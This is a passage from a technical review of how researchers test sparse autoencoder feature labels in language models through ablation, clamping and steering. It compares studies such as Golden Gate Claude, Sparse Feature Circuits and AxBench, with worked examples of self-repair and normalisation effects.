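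One such route is feature splitting, in which one SAE spreads over several features what another SAE puts into one. Suppose a single bridge feature would add 2 to the logit of "Golden". If four features add 0.5 each instead, removing any one of them lowers the logit by too little to pass a threshold of 1. Cho and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, they compared TopK SAEs of the same size that differed in how many features could be active at once. With 25 active features, removing a single-token feature lowered the target's logit by 0.152 on average. With 100, the average drop was 0.036, about a quarter as large. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend, however, so the number of active features can't be the whole explanation.

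Removing a token's feature can also have a much larger effect with one SAE than with another. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with a Gemma Scope SAE and by 2.72 with a BatchTopK SAE.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this sort of variation in two image models. Li trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting point, paired each feature with the one in another SAE whose decoder vector matched it best, and ablated the two separately. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Depending on the model, layer and SAE size, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder vectors. A pair may fail because the second SAE has split the feature. An ablation result therefore applies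 to one feature in one SAE, and retraining the SAE may change it even though the model stays the same.

If other parts of the model duplicate a feature's effect, removing that feature may have no measurable effect, just as removing either input alone changes nothing in the OR circuit. The same feature may still steer the model when forced on.

Later layers can also compensate for the ablation, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

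*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair for individual attention heads. When a head is ablated, self-repair is the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change that would occur if the rest of the model stayed the same. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. On a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training text, many of the model's heads showed some self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

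Some of this repair involves no backup component. Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial part, possibly 30%, to the final normalisation. If the divisor is s before ablation and s′ afterwards, the change in a token's logit is

(s / s′ − 1) × old logit + (s / s′) × change in direct effect

Removing a component usually makes the state smaller, so s / s′, the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, is above 1 and the remaining contributions grow. If the old logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and s / s′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the 0.5 drop that removing the head would otherwise cause.

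Measuring the difference between the correct token's logit and a rival's would have revealed the head's effect. Suppose the nearest rival had a logit of 13 and received nothing from the head. After ablation, its logit rises to 13.26, while the correct token's falls from 15 to 14.79. The difference shrinks from 2 to 1.53, and this drop of 0.47 is almost the full direct effect. Normalisation rescales all logits together, so measuring the difference between two of them removes most of this kind of self-repair. It does not correct for attention heads or MLP layers that compensate for the ablated head.

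The change in the divisor also depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, in 99% when they used its average output, and in every case when they used zero. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of a token that the head had been promoting. These results are for whole heads, and a single SAE feature usually contributes a smaller part of the state, so removing it should change the divisor less.

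### Removing features in groups

The obvious reply to splitting and redundancy is to remove all the features that might share a job. For a set S, the operation is

x′ = x − Σ z_i d_i, with i running over S

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this formula and compares each selected set with random sets of the same size. The comparison matters because removing enough features of any kind damages the model.

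Marks and colleagues used group ablation to study subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". On sentences they had not used to select the features, removing only a few of the top-ranked ones eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all SAE error terms left in place. They had to remove hundreds of neurons to get the same result. The small number of features is the informative part of the result, since removing features ranked by estimated effect would be expected to do some damage.

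"Sparse Feature Circuits" describes a second experiment, which used feature labels to choose which features to ablate. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found 67 features that contributed to its decisions and examined the passages that activated each one and the tokens most affected by its removal. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero.

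They then tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Its output matched the person's gender 54.0% of the time, down from 87.4%, where chance is 50%. For comparison, they used gender labels from the balanced data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to detecting gender. Removing those gave almost the same results, 88.5% and 54.3%. People who chose features by reading them therefore did about as well as a method that used the gender labels.

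Hoang and Chatterjee selected groups of features by their activity rather than their effect. They gave Gemma-2-2B four tasks that depend on information in the prompt. For each task, they picked features that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of examples and across nearly all versions of the prompt. They removed each group at the final position, kept the SAE error term, and tested only examples that the unmodified model had answered correctly, so accuracy without ablation was 100%. Control groups were the same size and had similar activation frequencies and strengths. The figures below are for a TopK SAE with about 65,000 features.

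| Task | Features removed | Accuracy after removal | Average accuracy after removing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier phrase | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Give the label that the prompt assigns to a set of words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Complete a rule about made-up categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word, following examples | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Without the nine features in the second row, the model fails more than four times out of five. This is much closer to strict necessity than a small drop in a logit. The groups mattered less in a ReLU SAE for the same layer, where removing 78 features left accuracy on the made-up rules at 71.3% and removing five left accuracy on copying at 95.7%.

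A successful group ablation supports a claim about the group, but it doesn't show that each feature in the group is necessary. Ablating only one or two of the features could cause most of the damage. The features may also do different things: some of the nine could signal that the prompt has a particular format, and others that an answer comes next.

### The same feature in different contexts

An average over many prompts can also hide a feature's effect. If ablation raises a token's logit by 1 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest, the average change is zero even though ablation changes the logit in every context. Hoang and Chatterjee therefore removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes across the whole vocabulary.

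Each removal gives a long list of numbers, one change per token. Dividing the list by its length leaves a direction v, and the agreement between n contexts is the average cosine over all pairs:

agreement = Σ (v_a · v_b) / (n(n − 1)), summed over all ordered pairs of different contexts

Agreement is 1 if every removal shifts the logits in the same proportions and close to 0 if the shifts are unrelated. Hoang and Chatterjee counted a feature as having one consistent direction, which they call a directed ray, if agreement was at least 0.80. They also looked for weaker structure, such as effects that vary but stay within a few shared directions.

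They expected the results to depend on the feature's role, which they described with two terms from programming. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. Removing a copying feature should make "apple" less likely in one prompt and "car" less likely in another, so its effects would point in different directions even if it did the same job each time.

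The pointer-like features came from the four tasks above. To find value-like features, Hoang and Chatterjee searched for features needed to change the country a model associates with a city. The table totals the results for three SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Some pointer-like features appear under more than one task.

| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
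| A few shared directions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Other structured patterns | 0 | 26 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 2,589 |
| No category fitted | 159 | 5,960 |
| Too few usable contexts | 0 | 8,750 |
| Total | 239 | 19,382 |

Ablation effects stayed within a few shared directions for 19% of the value-like features with enough contexts, compared with about 1% of the pointer-like ones. They rarely followed a single consistent direction in either group. For most features, then, the tokens that ablation suppresses in one prompt are a poor guide to those it will suppress in another.

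The contrast between the groups is weaker evidence than these counts suggest. In the ReLU SAE, the search selected 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary, and so many are unlikely to be specifically about which country a city is in. Including unrelated features would make consistent effects look rarer than they are among real country features. The two groups also came from different selection procedures and prompts, so the features' roles may not explain the whole difference. All the results come from one layer of one model.

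If a feature is correctly labeled "copies an earlier word", ablating it should lower the logit of whichever word the model is supposed to copy. Because that word varies between prompts, an experimenter could find that its logit drops consistently even though the changes across the vocabulary have almost nothing in common. A diffuse pattern of changes therefore doesn't refute the label.

### What the readout can say about a label

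An ablation result supports one label over another only to the extent that the result is more likely if the first label is correct. Suppose removing a feature has a 90% chance of lowering a certain logit if the correct label is "Golden Gate Bridge", and an 85% chance if it is "San Francisco landmarks". Observing the drop then multiplies the odds in favor of the first label by 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. If the chance under the second label were only 10%, the same drop would multiply the odds by 9.

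Cho and colleagues' readout tests few labels by this standard. A drop in the "Manhattan" logit after ablation is evidence that the feature promotes "Manhattan" as the next token, but the label "the word 'Manhattan'" only describes what makes the feature fire. Liu and Deng's ablation check is similarly limited because it tested the tokens from the decoder projection, not a label written from activating passages.

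Ablating a feature on more prompts adds nothing to what its activations already show if the feature is inactive on those prompts. Suppose ablation makes the model less likely to predict "Golden" on a prompt about San Francisco's best-known bridge but changes nothing on a prompt about the Brooklyn Bridge. If the feature is off throughout the second prompt, ablation subtracts zero, so the output could not have changed.

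New evidence requires prompts on which the feature fires and tokens for which the labels give different predictions. For example, "Golden" and "Alcatraz" are both plausible later in a sentence that starts "From the ferry in San Francisco Bay we could see". Suppose the feature fires on this prompt. If it represents the Golden Gate Bridge specifically, removing it should lower the model's score for a continuation about the bridge relative to one about Alcatraz. If it represents landmarks in general, both scores should fall by similar amounts.

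The biography experiment by Marks and colleagues passes a test of this kind for a group of features. If their interpretation was right, removing the features would make the classifier worse at detecting gender but not profession. Removing features that were merely important to the classifier would have hurt both. The experiment can't distinguish between more detailed labels, though, because someone could have removed the same feature whether they labeled it "the pronoun 'she'" or "women's first names".

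## Clamping and steering as evidence that a feature is sufficient

Clamping is most useful on text where the feature is off, because ablation has no effect there. The experimenter forces the feature on and checks whether the output changes as expected from the label.

### Two ways to force a feature on

Clamping sets the activation of feature i to a chosen value c:

x′ = x + (c − z_i) d_i

Additive steering adds a fixed amount a, whatever the current activation is:

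x′ = x + a d_i

If a equals c, clamping and steering are identical wherever the feature is off but differ where it already fires. The table shows what each adds along d_i for a feature whose highest observed activation is 10.

| Intervention | Added where the feature is off | Added where it fires at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 5 | +5 | −1 |
| Clamp to 20 | +20 | +14 |
| Add 20 | +20 | +20 |

Clamping to 5 therefore weakens the feature on the text that activates it most.

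Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, use the word "clamping" for a slightly different operation. With d_i scaled to length 1, it is

x′ = x + (c − x · d_i) d_i

The version of clamping by Lin and colleagues subtracts everything the state contains along the feature's direction d_i, including what overlapping features put there. Suppose the feature is off but other features contribute 3 in its direction. Clamping the SAE activation to 20 adds 20, which leaves a total of 23, whereas their version adds 17, which leaves 20.

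Researchers also set steering strength on different scales. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the feature's own maximum activation. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) add a multiple of the activation of whichever feature is strongest on the current text. If that feature is at 50 and the steered feature has never exceeded 10, a factor of 10 adds 500, which is 50 times the steered feature's maximum. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) choose strengths based on the length of the model's state. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose state averages about 1,577 in length on their prompts, they add vectors of length up to 1,000.

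### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

Templeton and colleagues clamped the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature of Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest observed activation at every token position, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a steered version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model advised spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

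This evidence for the label is not circular, because Templeton and colleagues had interpreted the feature only from the text that activates it, and they intervened where it was inactive. The intervention could have had no effect or promoted something unrelated. The result also helps to distinguish the label from alternatives. A feature for San Francisco landmarks might have made the model talk about Alcatraz or the cable cars. If such a feature would make the model focus on this one bridge in a quarter of tests, and a feature for the bridge itself would always do so, the result multiplies the odds of the narrower label over the broader one by 4.

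The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration showed that clamping the feature to ten times its maximum activation was sufficient to make the model talk about the bridge, judging by readers' impressions of its replies to the prompts people tried. The demonstration did not include a control feature or a count of how often replies mentioned the bridge, and the researchers had chosen a feature that was easy to interpret.

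*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports several cases in which clamping a feature changed the model's output. Clamping the "Transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activation made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not. Clamping the "Code error" feature to a high value on correct code made the model invent an error message. Clamping it to a negative value on faulty code made the model predict what the code would have printed without the bug. The encoder never produces negative activations, so the effect on faulty code depends on a value the feature cannot take without intervention.

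Templeton and colleagues also tested whether such effects require SAE features. For seven concepts, they steered with the difference between the average state on a few positive examples and the average state on a few negative ones. This worked about as well as the SAE feature for two concepts but did not steer usefully for the other five, which included code errors. However, they had picked concepts for which feature steering already worked, which biases the comparison in favour of the features.

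### From no effect to repetition

Increasing the strength of steering usually changes the kind of effect it has. Arad and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the prompt "She saw a" and steered it with a feature whose projected tokens were all forms of "hair". At low strength, the continuation was about a woman in black clothes and didn't mention hair. At the best strength, it was about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At high strength, the model wrote "hair" over and over.

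In larger models, the output can drift off topic before it breaks down. In *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question, with and without steering on a "Gender bias awareness" feature. Without steering, the model offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a factor of 5, it wrote "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At a factor of 12, it rambled about women in elementary teaching and never completed the sentence.

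Part of the explanation is that later layers normalise the state before using it, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else. If the added vector is perpendicular to the state and r times as long, the normalised state keeps 1/√(1 + r²) of its original content, and the added direction has a strength of r/√(1 + r²).

| Length of the added vector, relative to the state | Original content that remains | Strength of the added direction |
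|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 45% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 32% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 99.5% |

Beyond a ratio of about 3, extra strength hardly makes the feature more prominent but continues to erase information about the text the model has read. The state becomes almost the same at every position, which is consistent with the model repeating one token endlessly. Templeton and colleagues saw such repetition at around 100 times a feature's maximum activation. The ratio also varies within a single run because the state's length changes. In Qwen3-1.7B, the state has a length of about 840 on tokens the model generates, so a vector of length 1,000 has a ratio of 1.2 there but only 0.6 on the average prompt token.

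Stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the labelled concept. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B with a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" while asking the model about its identity. Without steering, 87.5% of replies contained a disclaimer. With a steering vector of length 1,000, none did. At length 500, the model replied in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer, although only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the feature fires but not what it causes. A fairer test of sufficiency would have used prompts that rarely lead to disclaimers, because a rate of 87.5% leaves little room for an increase.

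Researchers often check whether a model has broken down by looking for repeated loops and abnormal length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that these checks detected no breakdown at some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of its usual level. They then screened 50 features of the Qwen model for other coherent changes of style and found none, because the text had already degenerated at the strengths that changed its style. An experimenter who reports results at only one strength may therefore mistake partial breakdown for an effect of the feature.

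### Routes the model does not normally use

The main objection to clamping is that a forced value may affect the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a feature's activation z never exceeds 10 without clamping, and a later layer adds ReLU(z − 12) to the logit of "bridge". The feature normally has no effect on this logit, but clamping it to 100 adds 88. An experimenter who saw this increase might conclude that the model normally uses the feature to talk about bridges.

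Steering a feature can also change a model's behavior through a simpler mechanism than the feature's label suggests. Lin and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model backtrack in its reasoning. The feature could represent the model's uncertainty, or it could just make the word "Wait" more likely, after which the model reconsiders because of what it has written. A judge who sees only that the model backtracked couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

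For these reasons, a positive result is best described as sufficiency under forcing. It shows what the model does when someone sets the feature to a particular value, but it does not establish that the feature has the same effect at its ordinary values.

In the ReLU example, clamping within the feature's observed range, at 10 or less, would correctly show no effect. But Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature normally fires together with several related features, while they changed only one. If so, the extra strength makes up for the related features being off. Even a value within the observed range can then create an unusual state, because the feature is on without the others that usually fire with it.

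A more sensitive readout can make weaker interventions informative. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B distinguishes its default assistant voice from roles such as an English teacher or a talking dog. They drew a line from the model's average internal state as an assistant to its average state in a role. They then steered with several storytelling features at a quarter or half of a typical peak activation. Adding each feature moved the state towards the roles, and subtracting it moved the state towards the assistant. These shifts were larger than random features with the same alignment to the line would have produced.

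These strengths are much safer than ten times the maximum, but they don't guarantee a natural value for every feature. Danilov and colleagues used the peak activation averaged over many features, so a feature with an unusually low peak could still be pushed above its own range. The readout is also further from behaviour, because a small shift in the internal state may not change any of the model's words.

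### Control directions

If almost any large push changes a model's output, a change is weak evidence about a particular feature. Danilov and colleagues tested this by steering each feature at plus and minus twice its peak activation on 12 prompts about the assistant's identity, role play and stories, which gave 72 replies per feature. A language model judge compared these with unsteered replies and described any consistent effect. A feature passed if, in at least two of the six combinations of prompt type and direction, at least 10 of the 12 replies showed the effect. The judge identified which replies showed an effect with about 92% accuracy, measured against a human annotator.

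They then ran the same test on 50 random directions per layer, steering by similar amounts. Of these, 72% also passed at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22. Consistency alone is therefore poor evidence that a feature represents anything.

The kind of effect was more informative. Among features that passed, 25%, 16% and 15% at the three layers made the text more vivid and literary, compared with 0%, 3% and 0% of the random directions that passed. Fifteen features made role-played characters act like an AI assistant, and no random direction did. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Danilov and colleagues had selected the features for being active in these settings. A random sample of SAE features would be a closer control. Danilov and colleagues also wrote their labels after reading the steered text, so the same text can't be used to test them.

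Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B strongly against three features at once, which made the model's state about 1.5 times as long. As a control, they steered it in random directions that lengthened the state equally. A detector found empty placeholder text in 7 of 72 replies (9.7%) when they steered against the three features and in 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) when they used random directions, so the damage depended on the direction of the push as well as its size. Random pushes of the same size still did some harm, reducing the usual variety of words by a third.

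Two pushes that distort the state equally may still change the output by different amounts, since later layers may amplify one direction and be barely affected by another. Suppose forcing a feature on raises the logit of "bridge" by 3 and moves other logits by 0.6 on average, while an equally long push along a control feature gives 0.5 and 0.1. The tested feature looks six times as effective, but in both cases "bridge" moves five times as much as the other tokens. If effects grow in proportion to strength, pushing six times as hard along the control would give the same result. Matching the total change in output before comparing the change in the labelled concept avoids mistaking a larger overall effect for a more specific one.

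### Side effects

Steering a feature may produce the labelled concept but also change many other things, in which case the label describes only part of the feature's effect. Durmus and colleagues measured such changes in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, using steering factors from −20 to 20, and tested the model on general knowledge, medical questions, social bias and opinions on political topics.

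Steering with any of the 29 features at factors between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on general-knowledge accuracy, which fell sharply outside that range. If the factors use the same scale as the Golden Gate demonstration, its strength of 10 was well outside the range, so a model can evidently hold a conversation about the bridge at a strength that would make it noticeably worse at other tasks.

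Side effects also occurred within the sweet spot. As the factor for "Gender bias awareness" rose from −5 to 5, the model's gender-bias score rose by 10%, but its age-bias score rose by 13%. On questions about immigration, a feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased it by only 3.9%. Someone who looked only at the immigration questions could easily have mislabeled the abortion feature.

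This spillover might come from the steering method, an inaccurate label, or associations between topics in the model. Durmus and colleagues found similar effects when they used prompts instead of features. The model chose the anti-immigration answer 51% of the time when told to generally oppose abortion and 16% when told to generally support abortion rights, though the figure was 41% when it was told to strongly support them. This suggests that at least some of the spillover comes from associations the model already has.

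Anthropic acknowledges that its method may create states that are "ungrammatical" for the model. The method also changes how the model processes the question, since the researchers steered at every token of the prompt. Steering only while the model writes its reply would avoid this. Steering without SAE features has side effects too. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a study of steering and social bias, reports that steering fine-tuned models mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

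### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues propose two scores for finding features that are good for steering. Both use the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector promotes most, according to decoder projection.

The input score is the share of a feature's top-activating tokens that are also among these 20. To calculate the output score, they force the feature on after the words "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of its 20 tokens. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

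(1 − r / V) × p

The output score is this value with steering minus the value without it. For a token near the top of a large vocabulary, the bracket is almost 1. The token's probability without steering is usually close to 0, so the score is roughly its probability after steering. The "hair" feature scored 0.81, so the model was very likely to write a form of "hair" immediately after "In my experience,".

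Among 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, those in early layers had high input scores but output scores near zero. Features in the last third of the layers showed the reverse, and those in the middle scored low on both. Few features scored high on both.

Some features seem mainly to detect input tokens and others to affect the output, but part of this pattern may come from the measurement. Both scores rely on the assumption that the projected tokens describe the feature, which is often untrue before the last layers, and Gemma's tied weights alone can raise input scores in early layers. A low output score can mean that a feature has little effect or that it affects tokens other than the projected ones.

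Whether steering succeeds depends on whether the label describes the word the model has just read or the word it will write. One layer 8 feature, whose projected tokens were all forms of "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". One would expect this if the feature indicates to later layers that the current word is "primary", so the result supports that label, although Arad and colleagues count it as a failure to steer. Similarly, a feature for "contact" produced "lenses".

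Arad and colleagues then counted how often steered text contained the feature's own 20 projected tokens. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no such increase. But the output score and the token count both rise when a feature promotes its projected tokens, and steering in the last layers promotes them almost by arithmetic. The result therefore mostly shows that a feature that promotes these tokens on one prompt also tends to do so on others, and doesn't independently confirm what the feature means.

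### AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, provides a more independent measure. A language model gives each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including a given concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a fluent reply that ignores the concept scores zero. In the original results, steering with SAE features did far worse than asking the model to include the concept.

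The table gives the scores that Arad and colleagues list for Gemma-2-9B at two layers. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, original result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
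| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from dropping features with low output scores, but that figure compares their filtered results with the original ones. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the improvement is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31.

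They suggest that their unfiltered scores may have been higher because they used a different sample of instructions or because ratings from an outside language model are unstable. Averaging each rating over five replies before taking the harmonic mean may also have raised their scores, since AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each reply. For example, if one reply includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and another does the opposite, their ratings could be (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2). Each has a harmonic mean of 0, but averaging the ratings first gives (1, 1, 2), which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. Filtering out a feature also removes its concept, so the filtered scores cover an easier set of concepts than the scores for prompting.

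The gap had narrowed further by 2026 but not closed. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that fired often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, then removed those with output scores below 0.001. They also chose the best strength for each feature separately, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. Steering with these features came close to LoRA but remained behind prompting.

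Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned their labelling method to increase the concept ratings of steered text, so the steering results are a less independent test of the labels. As a safeguard, they left one of their two layers and four of the 11 Stack Exchange sites out of this tuning.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers with many features at once, choosing them by how often they fire in two reference datasets. When this works, it is evidence about the combination of features and doesn't confirm the label of any one of them.

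A low AxBench score is not strong evidence against a label, since a feature may have the labelled effect but be less convenient than a prompt. A high score does not distinguish between related labels, because the judge is told the target concept and only decides whether the text includes it. A reply about the Golden Gate Bridge would get full marks for "Golden Gate Bridge", "San Francisco landmarks" or "suspension bridges". To compare these labels, the judge would have to choose between them without knowing which one the researcher prefers.

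### Concepts spread over several features

Danilov and colleagues prefer steering to ablation when several features share a concept, because the remaining features, or the same information at other token positions, can make up for the one removed. In a preliminary check, they found that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it. Steering adds to the signal instead of removing one of its sources, so redundancy doesn't hide the effect.

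Suppose four features have nearly the same decoder direction and each fires at 5 when a text is about the bridge, so together they contribute about 20. Ablating one leaves about 15, which may be enough for the model to answer as before. Clamping one to 20 on an unrelated text supplies their usual combined contribution, so it shows a clear effect even if ablation shows none.

But if none of the four features ever exceeds 5, clamping one of them to 20 to overcome the redundancy sets it to at least four times its natural maximum, so the objection about unnatural values applies again. And if their decoder vectors point in different directions, strengthening one feature can't replace the others.

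Clamping all four features to 5 would avoid both problems and keep the state closer to one the model normally produces. The result would support a claim about the group. If clamping only one feature to 5 did nothing, that feature could still be relevant, because it might have an effect only in combination with the other three.

Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering creates unusual states and that their choice of strength is a convention. They therefore draw conclusions from the direction and consistency of an effect, not from how it changes with strength. Two features shift Gemma between speaking as an assistant and speaking as a character, but they caution against treating these features as necessary or sufficient for that shift. They explain why steering a feature can succeed even when ablating it fails, but leave open whether the model needs the feature.

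## Whether activation evidence predicts what an intervention will do

Researchers often choose a feature because it activates on the expected inputs, then ablate it or steer with it. This assumes that a feature's activations predict its effects. Several studies have tested this assumption by scoring the same labels or features on both activation evidence and intervention evidence.

### One set of labels, tested on inputs and by intervention

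An early comparison used neurons rather than SAE features. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the labels that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL neurons in the project by Bills and colleagues. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

For the input test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the label. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fitted its label (recall), and 50% of the strings on which it fired fitted the label (precision). Huang and colleagues, like EleutherAI, use these two terms the other way round. The average F1 score was 0.56. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the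 week" fired in sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not in one about Thursday.

The intervention test swapped neuron values between two prompts. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran these swaps for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. They swapped groups of neurons chosen by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked them to the concept, by how much more they fired on the concept's tokens than on other tokens in the test prompts, or at random.

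On most tasks, neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than chance but far worse than those chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping all the neurons. Activations measured on the task's own prompts therefore helped predict the result of an intervention, but the labels lacked most of that information.

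Even the successful groups contained hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. A neuron can also fail this test when its description is accurate. For example, "years" perfectly describes a neuron that fires at 4 on every year, but swapping its value between 2023 and 2000 replaces 4 with 4, which changes nothing. The failed swap refutes the claim that the neuron encodes which year appears, but is consistent with the neuron detecting years.

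### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, asked whether labels written from a feature's effects would describe those effects better. They compared three sources of evidence for the labels:

- passages that activate the feature, mostly the strongest ones
- the 50 tokens that decoder projection ranks highest and the 50 it ranks lowest
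- the tokens whose logits change most, on average, when the feature is clamped on during 32 random snippets of text

GPT-4o mini wrote a label from each kind of evidence. The study covered features from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 Small, and neurons from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. This test is easy to pass, although a label fails if the feature stays off on all ten sentences.

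For the output test, the researchers clamped the feature on at four strengths while the model continued each of three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", which produced 12 texts. They produced two more sets of 12 by clamping two random features, with strengths chosen to disturb the model's next-token predictions by similar amounts. A judge then saw the label and all three sets and had to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

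For SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream, the judge picked the right set for 49.2% of labels written from activating passages, 54.9% of those written from clamping and 56.5% of those written from decoder projection (each ±2.2 points). If the judge recognised the right set in a share k of cases and guessed in the rest, its success rate would be k + (1 − k)/3. On that assumption, it recognised the steered text in about 24% of cases using labels from activating passages and about 35% using labels from projection. Activation evidence therefore predicts something about a feature's effect, but for most features the label did not help this judge.

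The ranking reversed when the labels were tested on inputs. For the Llama neurons, 85.6% of the labels from activating passages passed, compared with 74% of those from clamping and 71.2% of those from projection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also note that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several input scores and a score based on interventions. A label that accurately describes when a feature fires can therefore describe its effect less well than a label that scores lower on inputs.

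One of their features shows why a label may need to describe both what activates a feature and what amplifying it does. The feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" would be a good label by itself, but together they suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" in social and business contexts.

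Combining evidence also gave the best scores overall. For Gemma-2's residual features, adding projected or clamped tokens to the activating passages raised the pass rate on the input test by about 10 points, to 67%. The best combined labels passed the output test about 66% of the time. The main exception was an elaborate method for the Llama neurons that generated several labels from activating passages and kept the one that best predicted activations. Its labels passed the input test 89.8% of the time, more often than those from any combination.

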